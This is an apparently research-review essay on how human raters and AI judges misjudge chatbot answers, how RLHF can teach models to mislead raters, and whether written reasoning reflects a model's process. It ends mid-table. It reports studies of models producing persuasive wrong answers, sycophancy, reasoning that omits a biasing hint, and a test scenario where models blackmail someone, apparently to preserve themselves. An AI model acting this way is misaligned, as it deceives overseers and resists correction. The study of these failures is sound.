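There is a good case for asking raters to infer a user's context. Users leave out their purpose and circumstances because they expect a cooperative reader to work them out. A rater who refused to guess could hardly grade an answer to "What is the best team in the league?" Strict reading would also favour chatbots that answer the literal question but miss its point.

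The rater's guess about what the user meant may be wrong, and normally nothing in the process would reveal the error. Disagreement between raters gives some idea of how often guesses differ. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people had compared the same pairs of answers. They found that raters' preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, and that underspecified prompts contributed to 20% and 22% of the disagreements they examined.

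One such prompt was "Pretend you are a postgresql server", a type of database software. One chatbot described itself as a robust and scalable server. The other displayed the command prompt where a user would type. Both interpretations are reasonable, and a rater who knows databases might strongly prefer the second. Answer length was a more common source of disagreement, at 38% and 44%, so raters' different interpretations of the request explain only part of it.

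These percentages count only cases where raters disagreed. If all the raters picture the same user, but not the one who asked, they will agree and their ratings will look reliable. Even when raters did disagree, the reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested predicted about as clear a winner as when raters agreed. A chatbot trained on those predictions would learn to answer only one reading of the request.

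Search engine researchers have long had a way to avoid guessing what a user meant. *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023) treats the person who wrote a query as the best judge of its meaning, and counts any third party's disagreement with that person as an error. The trained assessors who labelled the documents in the test collection it used had also written the queries.

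But askers can misjudge answers too. A traveller who has never heard of the 90-day limit may be satisfied with an answer that omits it. Comparing raters' judgments with askers' can show whether raters guessed what the asker wanted, but not whether the answer was right.

### Raters compared with the people who asked

*How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025) compared users' ratings of their own chatbot conversations with ratings by outsiders. Crowd workers held conversations of about 20 messages with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 and then rated them. For 96 of the conversations, three outside raters read the text and answered the same questions, with instructions to judge as if they were the users.

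The outsiders did not reproduce the users' preferences well. A correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Here it was 0.14 for conversations about emotional experiences, which is too weak to distinguish from no relation, and 0.35 for conversations about factual topics. In one conversation, a user mentioned moving house in two weeks, and the chatbot replied "That's exciting!" and asked how they felt about it. The user rated the conversation 1 out of 5 for preference, while the outsiders averaged 3.67, although both thought the chatbot had been consistent.

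That user got a generous score from outsiders, but the study doesn't show that outsiders are more generous in general. In the emotional conversations, users averaged 3.47 and outsiders 3.50; in the factual ones, users averaged 3.96 and outsiders 3.56. However, the users' averages cover all 314 conversations, while the outsiders' cover only 96, which the researchers chose to include equal numbers at each level of how similar users found the chatbot's style to their own. Users tended to dislike conversations in which the style felt different, so their average for those 96 may well have been lower.

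The outsiders also agreed poorly with each other, which limits how closely their average could match anyone's scores. Users' own preferences change too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same answer again in 74% of cases where they had first called it much better, but in only 59% where they had called it slightly better. Some disagreement between raters and users would therefore remain even if raters guessed perfectly.

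Other recent comparisons replace either the rater or the user with an AI model. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used ratings that 90 people in China had given to chatbot replies while planning trips, meals, gifts or courses of study. Scores from AI judges without the user's history had correlations of 0.13 to 0.21 with the user's own ratings. The correlation was 0.36 for a judge given notes on that user's earlier ratings.

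Much of the improvement may come from learning how harshly each person scores, rather than what that person wanted. The notes recorded harshness as well as context about the user, and a much simpler method, which reused the score the same person had given in a similar earlier case, reached 0.33.

In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four AI judges tried to predict which parts of a personalised research tool's output its real users had liked. Even with examples and information about each user's papers and actions, they did no better than always guessing the more common answer.

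*PersonaCUABench* (2026) compared the scores of two human raters with those of users played by an AI model. The raters read the simulated user's dialogue and, if there was one, a profile. On a five-point scale, each rater gave the same score as the simulated user about 37% of the time. They matched a separate AI judge, also an outsider, 49% and 58% of the time. Outsiders may share a view of an answer that the person asking does not hold, although a simulated user has no real needs to misjudge.

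Giving raters a description of the user does not always solve the problem. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), human raters compared answers, some to ordinary prompts and some to prompts rewritten to include the requirements of a particular kind of user. Pairs of raters agreed 94% of the time on the ordinary prompts and 40% on the rewritten ones. The raters said they had trouble judging technical preferences they did not share or fully understand, such as a request for a particular analysis of an algorithm. The 40% figure comes from only 24 comparisons, and the rewritten prompts were longer. Still, the low agreement is a reason to doubt that the higher agreement Malaviya and colleagues found would extend to users whose needs are unfamiliar to the rater.

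### How raters treat clarifying questions

A chatbot could ask the user what they mean instead of leaving the rater to guess. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that ordinary rating discourages this. Raters usually judge only the next reply, when an answer that assumes one meaning looks complete and a clarifying question has not yet helped the user. In their example, GPT-4 and Gemini both answered a question about football without checking which sport the user meant.

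The bias should be worse if raters fill in missing parts of a request without noticing. A rater who takes "football" to mean soccer sees nothing to clarify, so asking which sport the user means looks like a waste of time and an answer about soccer looks correct. Zhang, Knox and Choi offer their suspicion to explain how chatbots behave, and did not measure it in human raters.

Evidence suggests that AI judges have this bias. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues had an AI model score replies to underspecified prompts out of 10. Replies that covered several possible meanings averaged 8.48, while replies that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. In six examples from a chatbot benchmark where one model had asked for clarification, that model lost five times. A reply that covers every meaning gives the user something straight away, so preferring it is not necessarily a mistake.

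Zhang, Knox and Choi propose letting raters see what a chatbot's clarifying question leads to before they judge it. The rater answers the question based on how she interprets the request, reads the chatbot's next reply, and then compares that reply with a direct answer. Several raters do this with their own interpretations, and the winning option is the one that gives the most raters what they expected. Ties go to the direct answer, so that chatbots don't learn to ask unnecessary questions.

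They tested the idea with AI models in place of the raters, on short factual questions for which human annotators had already recorded different acceptable answers. Three small language models trained on these judgements scored 4 to 5 points higher than with training on ordinary single-reply judgements, on a measure of how well their answers covered what the different users expected. The gain might be smaller with human raters, because their reading of a real request is rarely as definite as a recorded answer. But answering the chatbot's question would at least make them state what they had assumed.

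## Raters who approve fluent wrong answers

Raters also approve wrong answers when they know what the user asked and have some means of checking. In 2023 and 2024, three research teams measured how often this happens by comparing raters' verdicts with a more careful check. All three found many false positives, or wrong answers marked as right. Some raters may have silently corrected the mistake, while others may have trusted a confident tone or run out of time.

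### Errors in confident answers

Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo tested the effect of tone in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had AI models summarise news articles, describe products and explain how to do things. Before each request, they inserted an instruction that raters never saw. The instruction was either to sound cautious and unsure, as if the topic were unfamiliar, to be authoritative and persuasive, to use very simple language, or to use very technical language.

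Paid online workers then marked the errors in 1,500 answers. The authors checked a sample of 300 themselves, or about 60 for each style. The table gives the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, and the share in which they found that the answer misrepresented something in the request, such as the article it was meant to summarise:

| Hidden instruction | Factual error: workers | Factual error: authors | Misrepresents request: workers | Misrepresents request: authors |
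|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

Workers reported the fewest factual errors in the assertive answers, although the authors found nearly the most there. Workers reported fewer than a tenth as many factual errors as the authors did in assertive answers, compared with more than half as many in cautious answers. Technical language made little difference to how many factual errors workers reported.

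The instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong, so the workers were not judging the same errors in each style. The authors' own percentages are also rough, because there were only about 60 answers per style. But the gap between workers and authors is too wide to dismiss, even for answers with no special instruction.

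The workers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence for checking a pair of answers, and Hosking and colleagues report median pay of more than £13 an hour. A typical worker therefore spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error each. That left little time to look anything up, and a worker who doesn't look facts up can judge an answer only by its tone.

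Repair is a better explanation for the summaries that misrepresented an article. The worker had just read the article, so she could have taken the summary to mean what the article said, much as people who know that Noah built the ark often don't notice when a question names Moses instead. But a worker who skimmed both texts would have missed the same errors, and nobody asked the workers what they thought the summaries said.

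The workers' general opinion of an answer also affected the errors they reported. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer the same model had written for a different request. Workers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though pairing an answer with the wrong request doesn't make its statements false. A good impression may similarly lead raters to overlook real errors.

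Even the errors that workers noticed had a modest effect on overall scores. In a separate experiment with 900 texts, one group marked errors and another gave scores from 1 to 5. A factual error lowered the expected score by 0.35 points, compared with 0.95 for a refusal to answer.

### Programmers who tested the code

The online workers had little time and perhaps little knowledge of the subjects. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, studied people with more of both. They gave 12 programmers, nearly all students, questions from the programming website Stack Overflow. For each question, the programmers rated an answer from ChatGPT and one from a person, without being told which was which. Five of the eight ChatGPT answers were wrong.

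The programmers could search the web and run code, and all of them tested part of at least one answer. They still missed the wrong answers 39% of the time. Overall, they rated ChatGPT's answers 3.21 out of 5 for correctness and the human answers 4.41.

The researchers later interviewed the programmers about why they had missed errors. Seven of the 12 said that the answers were thorough, easy to read and apparently well reasoned. Two said that ChatGPT's ability to write like a person had made them trust it. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between knowing a topic and catching errors in answers about it.

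Knowing the topic should help raters if they approve wrong answers out of ignorance, but it may hurt if they approve them because they fill in missing meaning. The absence of a link to topic knowledge therefore favours neither explanation. Twelve participants are also too few to reveal anything but a large effect, and they could skip topics they did not know.

Some of ChatGPT's errors would have been easy for a reader to repair. When one user asked how public, private and protected access differ in Java, ChatGPT gave long definitions of related ideas and never explained the difference. A programmer who already knew the difference could have read it into the definitions. But Kabir and colleagues also found code with faulty logic and calls to functions that did not exist, and the 39% covers all kinds of error together.

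These programmers were short of time too. They used all of their 20 minutes and got through about five questions on average, or about two minutes per answer, including reading the question and filling in the ratings. The study also used the free version of ChatGPT in 2023, which made mistakes in 52% of the 517 answers the researchers checked. Newer models make fewer and different mistakes, so 39% is not an estimate of what programmers miss today.

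### Wrong answers before and after training

Both studies took the AI's answers as they were. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes wrong answers harder to catch. They had people judge answers from the same model before and after this training, without telling them which was which.

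For the reading task, 35 people hired through the freelancing site Upwork saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and an AI's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and earned $3 if they were correct and $1.50 if not. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could run it on their own test cases. They earned up to $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and as little as $1 for a confident mistake. In both groups, the researchers had dismissed people who did badly or carelessly in a trial round, so these raters were probably better than average.

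The researchers trained the reading model twice, once with a general reward model that had learned from public votes between pairs of chatbot answers, and once with a task-specific one that had learned from people's judgements of arguments about similar passages. In the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the problem's two easiest tests. This imitated the raters, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

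| Task and reward | Change in approval | False positives before training | False positives after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, so the extra approval was almost entirely undeserved. The false positive rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. The share of raters who became less accurate ranged from 71% with the task-specific reward to 90% in programming.

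Lack of time helps explain why the rates were already high before training. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and hardly anyone can read that much in three minutes. But the time limit was the same after training, so it can't explain the increase by itself. Raters used the full three minutes both before and after, and for programs from the trained model they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests.

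According to Wen and colleagues, the trained model argued more consistently and gave more convincing evidence, some of which it invented or took selectively from the passage. Its programs were harder to read but more often passed the few tests raters wrote. One rater approved a wrong answer because the argument "provides the evidence needed and thus the answer is correct".

That rater took the evidence on the page at face value rather than completing a defective argument. This is more like accepting that Fred has children than adding a missing visa condition. The programming raters had run their tests and seen the program pass, so they drew a reasonable conclusion from too little evidence. After training, they were mostly only 75% confident in their wrong approvals.

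Raters did not always repair the untrained model's arguments either. They rejected some as nonsense, and objected to one that defended one answer at the start and the other at the end. A charitable reader could have picked the answer the model seemed to intend. The trained model's arguments needed less charity, and raters approved them more often. We would expect the opposite if repair were the main cause of the false positives. However, the researchers chose these examples and did not count how often raters gave each kind of reason.

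### A dispute over how the model was trained

In 2026, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast doubt on whether ordinary training would produce such a model. They found that the training code cut the reading passages to a small fraction of their length. Using the AI model GPT-4o to assess the shortened passages, they estimated that 86–88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no passage at all, so they could only favour arguments that sounded right. With both problems, the model had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

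Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, but gave both models the full passage, used a newer language model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%, the level expected from guessing. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from restoring the missing text.

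Wen's team replied to the critique, and their reply appears in the version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* They said that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts and that cutting texts short is common. They also said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long article. The critics answered that the original paper mentions neither choice and presents its training as standard.

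The critics did not repeat the human part of the study, and their findings do not affect what it measured. The raters had the whole passage, and they approved up to 70% of the wrong answers. The doubt is about how often normal training would produce such answers. The programming result is more secure. The code cut roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

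Another experiment by Wen and colleagues fits the critics' account. When they rewarded the model for correct answers instead of answers that a stand-in for human raters scored highly, correctness improved and false positives rose much less. The raters were equally pressed for time, but the model was no longer rewarded for being persuasive.

### How far to trust raters' reasons

Much of the evidence about what these raters were doing comes from the reasons they gave, but people can sincerely give reasons that do not explain their choice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two AI answers and then justify the choice on a new page. In four trials per person, that page labeled the rejected answer as the one they had selected. Participants failed to report 91% of these swaps.

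One participant chose an answer that connected the name "morning star" with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and the moon. The participant justified this answer as if they had chosen it, praising it as specific and accurate despite its plain factual error.

Other justifications referred to the answer the participant had originally picked, which suggests that the person remembered it without noticing the swap. Still others were too vague to match either answer. Some participants may also have noticed the swap and said nothing, since 40% showed some sign of awareness during or after the task.

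The reasons people gave in the earlier studies may therefore not be the real ones. Kabir's programmers explained their mistakes after learning of them, when a well-written answer was an easy thing to blame. Wen's raters wrote their reasons at the time, but a rater who had approved an answer for its tone could still have cited its evidence as the reason. Changes in behaviour, such as raters reporting fewer errors when answers became more assertive, are better evidence of what influenced them.

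### Rater error in 2025 and 2026

Wu's experiment also gives a recent indication of how reliable raters are. His participants agreed with the labels in a widely used set of comparisons published by Anthropic only 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Anthropic's own researchers agreed with its raters about 63% of the time.

Agreement with the existing labels doesn't measure accuracy directly, because the labels may be wrong. We can roughly estimate accuracy by assuming that one answer in each pair is truly better, and that Wu's participants and the original raters are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. If each picks the better answer with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 56.1% implies that p is about 67%, so each would be wrong on about a third of pairs. If they share some mistakes, they agree more often than this formula predicts,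 and the true error rate is higher. The calculation does not apply if many pairs have no better answer.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, found higher but still low agreement in a sample of 720 pairs from the same source. Their 33 raters were all taking a graduate computer science course and had an hour of training. Two raters gave the same verdict (one answer, the other, or neither) on 59% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.40. Scores for single answers had a kappa of 0.48, so comparing answers was no more reliable than scoring them separately. When the same person did both tasks, their scores and their comparison favored the same verdict only 60% of the time.

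These figures measure disagreement about which answer is better, and most of the pairs had no known correct answer. The figures therefore can't be compared with Wen's false positive rates, which came from questions with an answer key. They still suggest that a single rater's verdict is a weak signal.

### AI judges that score too high

If inflated scores always came from human habits of conversation, replacing the raters with AI models might remove them. But AI judges also give inflated scores. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, had four small open models decide whether passages were relevant to a search query, and compared their labels with those of trained human assessors. The table shows the results for one of the two test collections when the only choices were "relevant" and "not relevant":

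| Model | Rated too high | Rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 37.8% | 3.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.8% | 11.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 21.5% | 7.5% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 20.6% | 6.1% |

The two columns would be more alike if the models' mistakes were random. On a four-point scale, the models rated 47% to 62% of passages too high. Most of these errors were mild, such as calling an irrelevant passage slightly relevant. The models' confidence was about the same for wrong labels as for right ones, so a developer could not filter out the errors by discarding low-confidence labels.

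Yu and colleagues then had another AI model rewrite passages while keeping their meaning. Switching a passage between active and passive sentences did not affect its score. Shortening a passage lowered its score, and lengthening it raised the score if it was initially low. Earlier research they cite found that models also overrate irrelevant passages that contain the query's words.

So a judge can inflate scores by responding to length or matching words, without working out what an author meant. Some human inflation may have the same source, since the programmers also mentioned thoroughness. But the comparison does not rule out repair by AI models. They are trained on human writing, and often on human ratings, so they may have learned to read generously. A model that has learned the 90-day limit could also miss that an answer omits it. The four models are tiny by current standards, and larger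 ones may behave differently.

When the judges had to choose the more relevant of two passages, they changed their choice in 24–45% of pairs when the order of the passages changed. Yu and colleagues count these cases as ties. The judges rarely preferred the worse passage outright, but they often failed to see a difference in quality. A rater who fills in what the worse passage lacks would also be expected to produce ties, so a researcher could not tell from the ties alone which of the two had happened.

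Dsouza and Kovatchev found that AI models tend to agree with each other more than human raters do. If several AI judges share a preference for long passages, their agreement will make the inflated scores look reliable. The reasons AI judges give also deserve caution. Wu told 15 models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected, and nine almost always objected. But when he had the models first give their choice without reasons, one of the nine went from accepting 1.5% of the false reports to 51.7%. It had apparently been checking its earlier text and had no other record of its preference.

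### How rater error reaches the trained model

Developers can tolerate a good deal of random error in ratings. If a rater occasionally clicks the wrong button, the mistakes affect good and bad answers alike and make the difference between them look smaller. As long as fewer than half the labels are flipped, the better answer still comes out ahead, and collecting more labels makes this result more certain.

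More labels do not help if raters consistently favour a certain kind of wrong answer, because the reward model learns that preference too. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens next. They were studying sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with users who are wrong, but part of their analysis applies to any unwanted feature of an answer. In an idealised version of training, the model's new probability of giving an answer is

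P(answer after training) ∝ P(answer before training) × e^(β × reward)

where β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. If an unwanted kind of answer earns more reward on average than the alternatives, a small amount of training makes it more common. With stronger training, the highest-scoring answers matter most, so even a few unwanted answers with very high rewards can be enough.

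Suppose a model gives a correct answer 80% of the time and a wrong one 20%. The table combines this formula with the usual one for preferences, in which the reward difference depends on how often raters choose each answer. The rater percentages are all invented.

| What raters do | They choose the correct answer | Reward advantage of the correct answer | Wrong answers if β = 1 | Wrong answers if β = 3 |
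|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge carefully | 80% | 1.39 | 6% | 0.4% |
| Judge carefully, but 20% of labels are flipped at random | 68% | 0.75 | 11% | 3% |
| Silently correct the wrong answer, then pick at random | 50% | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| Trust the wrong answer's confident tone | 40% | −0.41 | 27% | 46% |

Random error by raters slows the model's improvement but does not prevent it. If every rater mentally corrects the wrong answer, training leaves the error rate unchanged. More training makes the model worse only if raters also like something about the wrong answer, such as its confident tone.

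Taking the majority vote of three raters helps only with random error. In the second row of the table, it would raise the share of correct choices from 68% to 76%. In the last row, it would lower the share from 40% to 35%, because the raters tend to make the same mistake.

Shapira and colleagues also show that the size of the change depends on how often the model gave the unwanted answer before training. If it almost never did, training has little to amplify. Training does not create the preference for that answer, which has to be in the reward already. In their computer experiments, rewards that favoured agreement over correction were common and shifted the model's behaviour in every setup the researchers tried.

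There is some evidence that training has made answers more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found that raters' scores for assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68. Llama 2, a model trained with human feedback, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers were of similar quality. The models differed in other ways too, and the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

Wu tested how random errors affect reward models by flipping a growing share of the labels in Anthropic's comparisons and training two small reward models on the result. Flipping 16% of the labels halved the average reward difference in the smaller model, and flipping 33% halved it in the larger one. With 10% flipped, the smaller model's accuracy at predicting which answer raters preferred fell by less than one percentage point, so a developer watching only accuracy would probably not have noticed the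 errors.

The damage also depended on which labels were wrong. Much of the signal remained when Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs in which one answer was most clearly better, but nearly all of it was lost when he flipped the 30% that were hardest to tell apart. Two answers that differ only in one missing condition are likely to be hard to tell apart, so errors from silent repair may be concentrated in the pairs where wrong labels do the most harm.

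Real data sets have contained large errors that went unnoticed for months. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of ratings. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. An error that raters share is even harder to find, because developers usually test a reward model on more labels from the same kind of raters. If those raters trust confident wrong answers, a reward model that has learned to favor those answers will score well on the test.

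## People who read an AI's written reasoning

Some raters judge only a model's final answer, but many models first write out a series of steps, which makes their answers more accurate. Developers and safety researchers read these steps, or have another AI model read them, to judge how the model reached its answer. Users often see a version too, although *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) notes that what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show seems to be a summary. The steps look like someone thinking aloud, with plans, doubts and corrections, so readers easily form a view about which thought led to which.

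### Removing one step at a time

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether that view is right. They treated each sentence as a step, and measured the influence of an earlier step on a later one as follows:

1. They picked a later sentence, the target, and deleted one earlier sentence, leaving the rest of the text before the target unchanged.
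2. The model wrote the target again from the shortened text. It always chose its most probable next word, so chance could not change the result.
3. Another AI model rated how similar the old and new targets were in meaning. A rating of 2 or lower out of 10 counted as influence, and 8 or higher as no influence. The researchers checked 200 of these judgements by hand and agreed with all of them.

They never deleted the sentence just before the target, because the model would simply have written it again.

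The researchers built 50 multiple-choice questions from reasoning that two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, wrote while correctly solving 15 school mathematics problems. Each question showed the reasoning up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, only one of which had influenced the target. As a hint, it also showed how the target would begin without the influential sentence.

Eighty people took the test online. All had English as their first language and at least a bachelor's degree, and the best scorers earned a bonus. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48%. A scientific background, frequent use of AI and more time per question made no significant difference.

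On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, which would almost never happen if they were guessing at random. They shared a view of how the text worked, but it was usually wrong. The paper's abstract lists the accuracy of the most popular choice on these questions as 42%, while its results section lists it as 40%, or 10 out of 25. If each popular choice had a one-in-four chance of being right, 10 or more would be right about 7% of the time, so this result could be luck.

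Readers' accuracy was 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 20.9% for Qwen3's. Qwen3's score is below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that reading its text led people away from the right answer. But each model supplied only about 25 questions, so a few misleading ones could explain the low score.

### A question about glasses

In one problem, a glass costs $5, every second glass costs 60% of that, and a man wants 16 glasses. DeepSeek-R1 worked out that eight pairs at $8 each cost $64, which is correct. It then wrote "Wait, is that right?", and this was the target. According to the hint, the model would have gone on to state the total cost if one of these sentences had been missing:

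| Option | Earlier sentence, shortened | Did removing it change the target? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Okay, let's see. | Yes |
| B | Every second glass is 60% of the price. | No |
| C | So every other glass is cheaper. | No |
| D | 60% of $5 is $3. | No |

Most people chose D, the only option with a calculation to doubt, but the model expressed the same doubt when D was removed. It dropped the doubt only when "Okay, let's see" was removed. That opening may set a hesitant, chatty style that makes later doubts more likely, though the experiment did not test this.

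Readers chose correctly more often when the model's step depended on the same sentence a person would need. In a problem about a dance class, the target sentence was "Let me calculate 25% of 16", and most people correctly chose the sentence that worked out that 16 students were left.

### Why ordinary reading misleads

A person who explains her reasoning chooses the steps her listener needs. Under Grice's maxim of relevance, the listener can therefore assume that each step is there because the next one depends on it, and that "okay, let's see" is padding. A model's written reasoning may not follow this maxim, because some training methods reward only the final answer. The steps then have to help the model reach that answer, but they don't have to show a reader how it did.

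*State over Tokens*, a follow-up paper by Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), compares the model to someone solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses her memory every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. She would write down what she needed to continue, perhaps in a private shorthand, and do much of the work in her head. An onlooker could wrongly assume that the board shows all her work, or that her notes mean what they would mean to anyone else. The model is in a similar position because the text is all that carries over from one word to the next. This argument shows how ordinary reading could fail, but it doesn't establish how often models use words in a private sense.

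Readers can also be wrong about motives. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) examined a test scenario in which AI models blackmail someone, apparently to preserve themselves. The models' reasoning included sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which most readers would take as the reason for the blackmail. The researchers had four models rewrite their reasoning many times from different points, and compared the outcomes with and without such sentences. Removing them made almost no difference to what the models did, while sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect.

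A model's written reasoning may never mention something that influenced its answer. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues told a model that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They selected 40 questions where this hint made the model choose that answer more often, and for each question they took a piece of reasoning that never mentioned the hint. They then copied growing portions of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The more they copied, the more often the model gave the professor's answer. The hint had apparently biased many small choices in the reasoning. For example, the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen the hint, and a reader is unlikely to notice such missing expressions of doubt.

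### Whether the test was fair

The deletion method can miss a real dependence when the text repeats itself. One of Levy's problems says that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, which has 20. In the target sentence, the model multiplied 4 by 20, and most participants chose an earlier sentence stating this ratio. The answer key marked their choice wrong, but the model had repeated the ratio just before the target, so deleting the earlier sentence left the other copy in place. The target still depended on the fact the participants had identified. The calculation in the glasses problem has the same flaw, because the next sentence repeats that every second glass costs $3.

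Other measures of influence have different limitations. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, had a model finish its reasoning 50 times from each point and measured how much each step raised the chance of reaching the original answer. They acknowledge that a logically necessary step can score zero if the model would have reached that answer anyway. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, compared two ways of measuring how a sentence affects later ones: regenerating the text without that sentence, and blocking the model's access to it. Across 20 pieces of reasoning, their results had an average correlation of only 0.20.

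A yes/no measure also loses information. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) instead measured how much less probable a later step became when they removed an earlier one. This graded measure predicted models' behaviour better than asking an AI model to read the reasoning and judge how much one step influenced another.

An unreliable answer key would lower everybody's score, so 29% may understate how well people read. But a better key might not raise scores much, because the wording may not reveal which steps mattered. Du and colleagues compare two sentences from a model's reasoning that both raise the possibility of a mistake. The one about the position of a point raised the model's chance of reaching its final answer from about 52% to 94%, while the one about the problem setup did not change it. AI judges that read such reasoning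 were poor at picking out the influential steps. Training them on examples helped, but mostly for reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. So even a reader who assumed nothing about the author might fail Levy's test. The fact that so many people chose the same wrong sentences is better evidence than their low scores that they add connections of their own.

The task was also unfamiliar, since people rarely have to predict the effect of removing a sentence. Participants did not improve significantly with practice, but they might have done better with a more natural question. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, asked 50 people which step led most directly to the final answer. Their agreement, on a scale like kappa, was only 0.30 for plain step-by-step reasoning, and 0.07 when they had to choose the step that supplied an important supporting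 fact. There was no answer key, so these figures do not measure whether the readers chose correctly.

Fatigue may also have contributed. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance? (2025)* reports that DeepSeek-R1's original reasoning was more mentally demanding and frustrating to read than summaries or explanations of it.

### Finding errors and missing steps

Written reasoning can help people find errors even if it poorly reflects how the model reached its answer, because a wrong sum is an error whether or not the model relied on it. Lim and colleagues planted single errors in short pieces of reasoning by GPT-5. With plain step-by-step text, participants found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and objected to 7.7% of the sound texts. When the text began with an explicit plan, they found 57.1% of the errors and objected to 19.2% of the sound texts, yet slightly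 more people preferred this format. The percentages are rough because each person judged only one text per format.

These errors were visible on the page. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, also tested missing steps. Each of 800 people saw a picture and a description of a moral situation, along with an AI's verdict and its reasoning. They said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and trusted the system:

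| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| A necessary step missing | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| A contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| An invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Park and colleagues suggest that readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to mention and accepted the argument without examining it. This would be silent repair, the closest parallel in these studies to the missing visa condition. People who missed a fault of any kind also gave about the same ratings as people who read sound reasoning, as we would expect if they had filled the gap.

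But the researchers did not ask participants to state the missing step, so some may never have thought of it. A missing step is also harder to spot than a contradiction, even for a reader who doesn't fill it in. Six AI models had the same difficulty. A prompt targeting missing steps raised their detection rate to 90%, but also led them to object to half of the sound reasoning. People told to look for gaps might become similarly suspicious, as they did with the Moses questions.

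### Misreading a process and overrating an answer

Levy's participants did not grade anything, and the models had solved every problem correctly. Someone who thought the $3 calculation had prompted the model's expression of doubt was wrong about the process, but would have been right to give the $64 answer full marks. The study therefore provides no evidence of inflated scores.

Palod and colleagues tested whether reasoning changes people's judgement of the answer. They gave high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian entrance exam, with answers by DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong. Each group of 25 people saw something different beside the answer:

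| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
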